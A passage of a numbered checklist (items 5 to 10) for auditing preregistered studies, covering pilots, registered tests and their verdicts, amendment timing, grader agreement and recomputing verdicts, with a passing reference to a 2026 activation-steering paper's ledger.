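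5. Look for the pilots, including any earlier confirmatory sets and their results.
6. List every registered test and find its verdict. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes this easy with a ledger that links each registered rule to the verdict it produced.
7. For each amendment, find out which results the researchers had seen when they made it.
8. If a test is unscoreable, check that the reason was already in the registration.
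9. If a person or a language model graded the outputs, look for agreement with blind human graders on outputs that nobody used to tune the instructions.
10. Recompute the verdict from the published interval, then change one defensible setting and see whether it survives.
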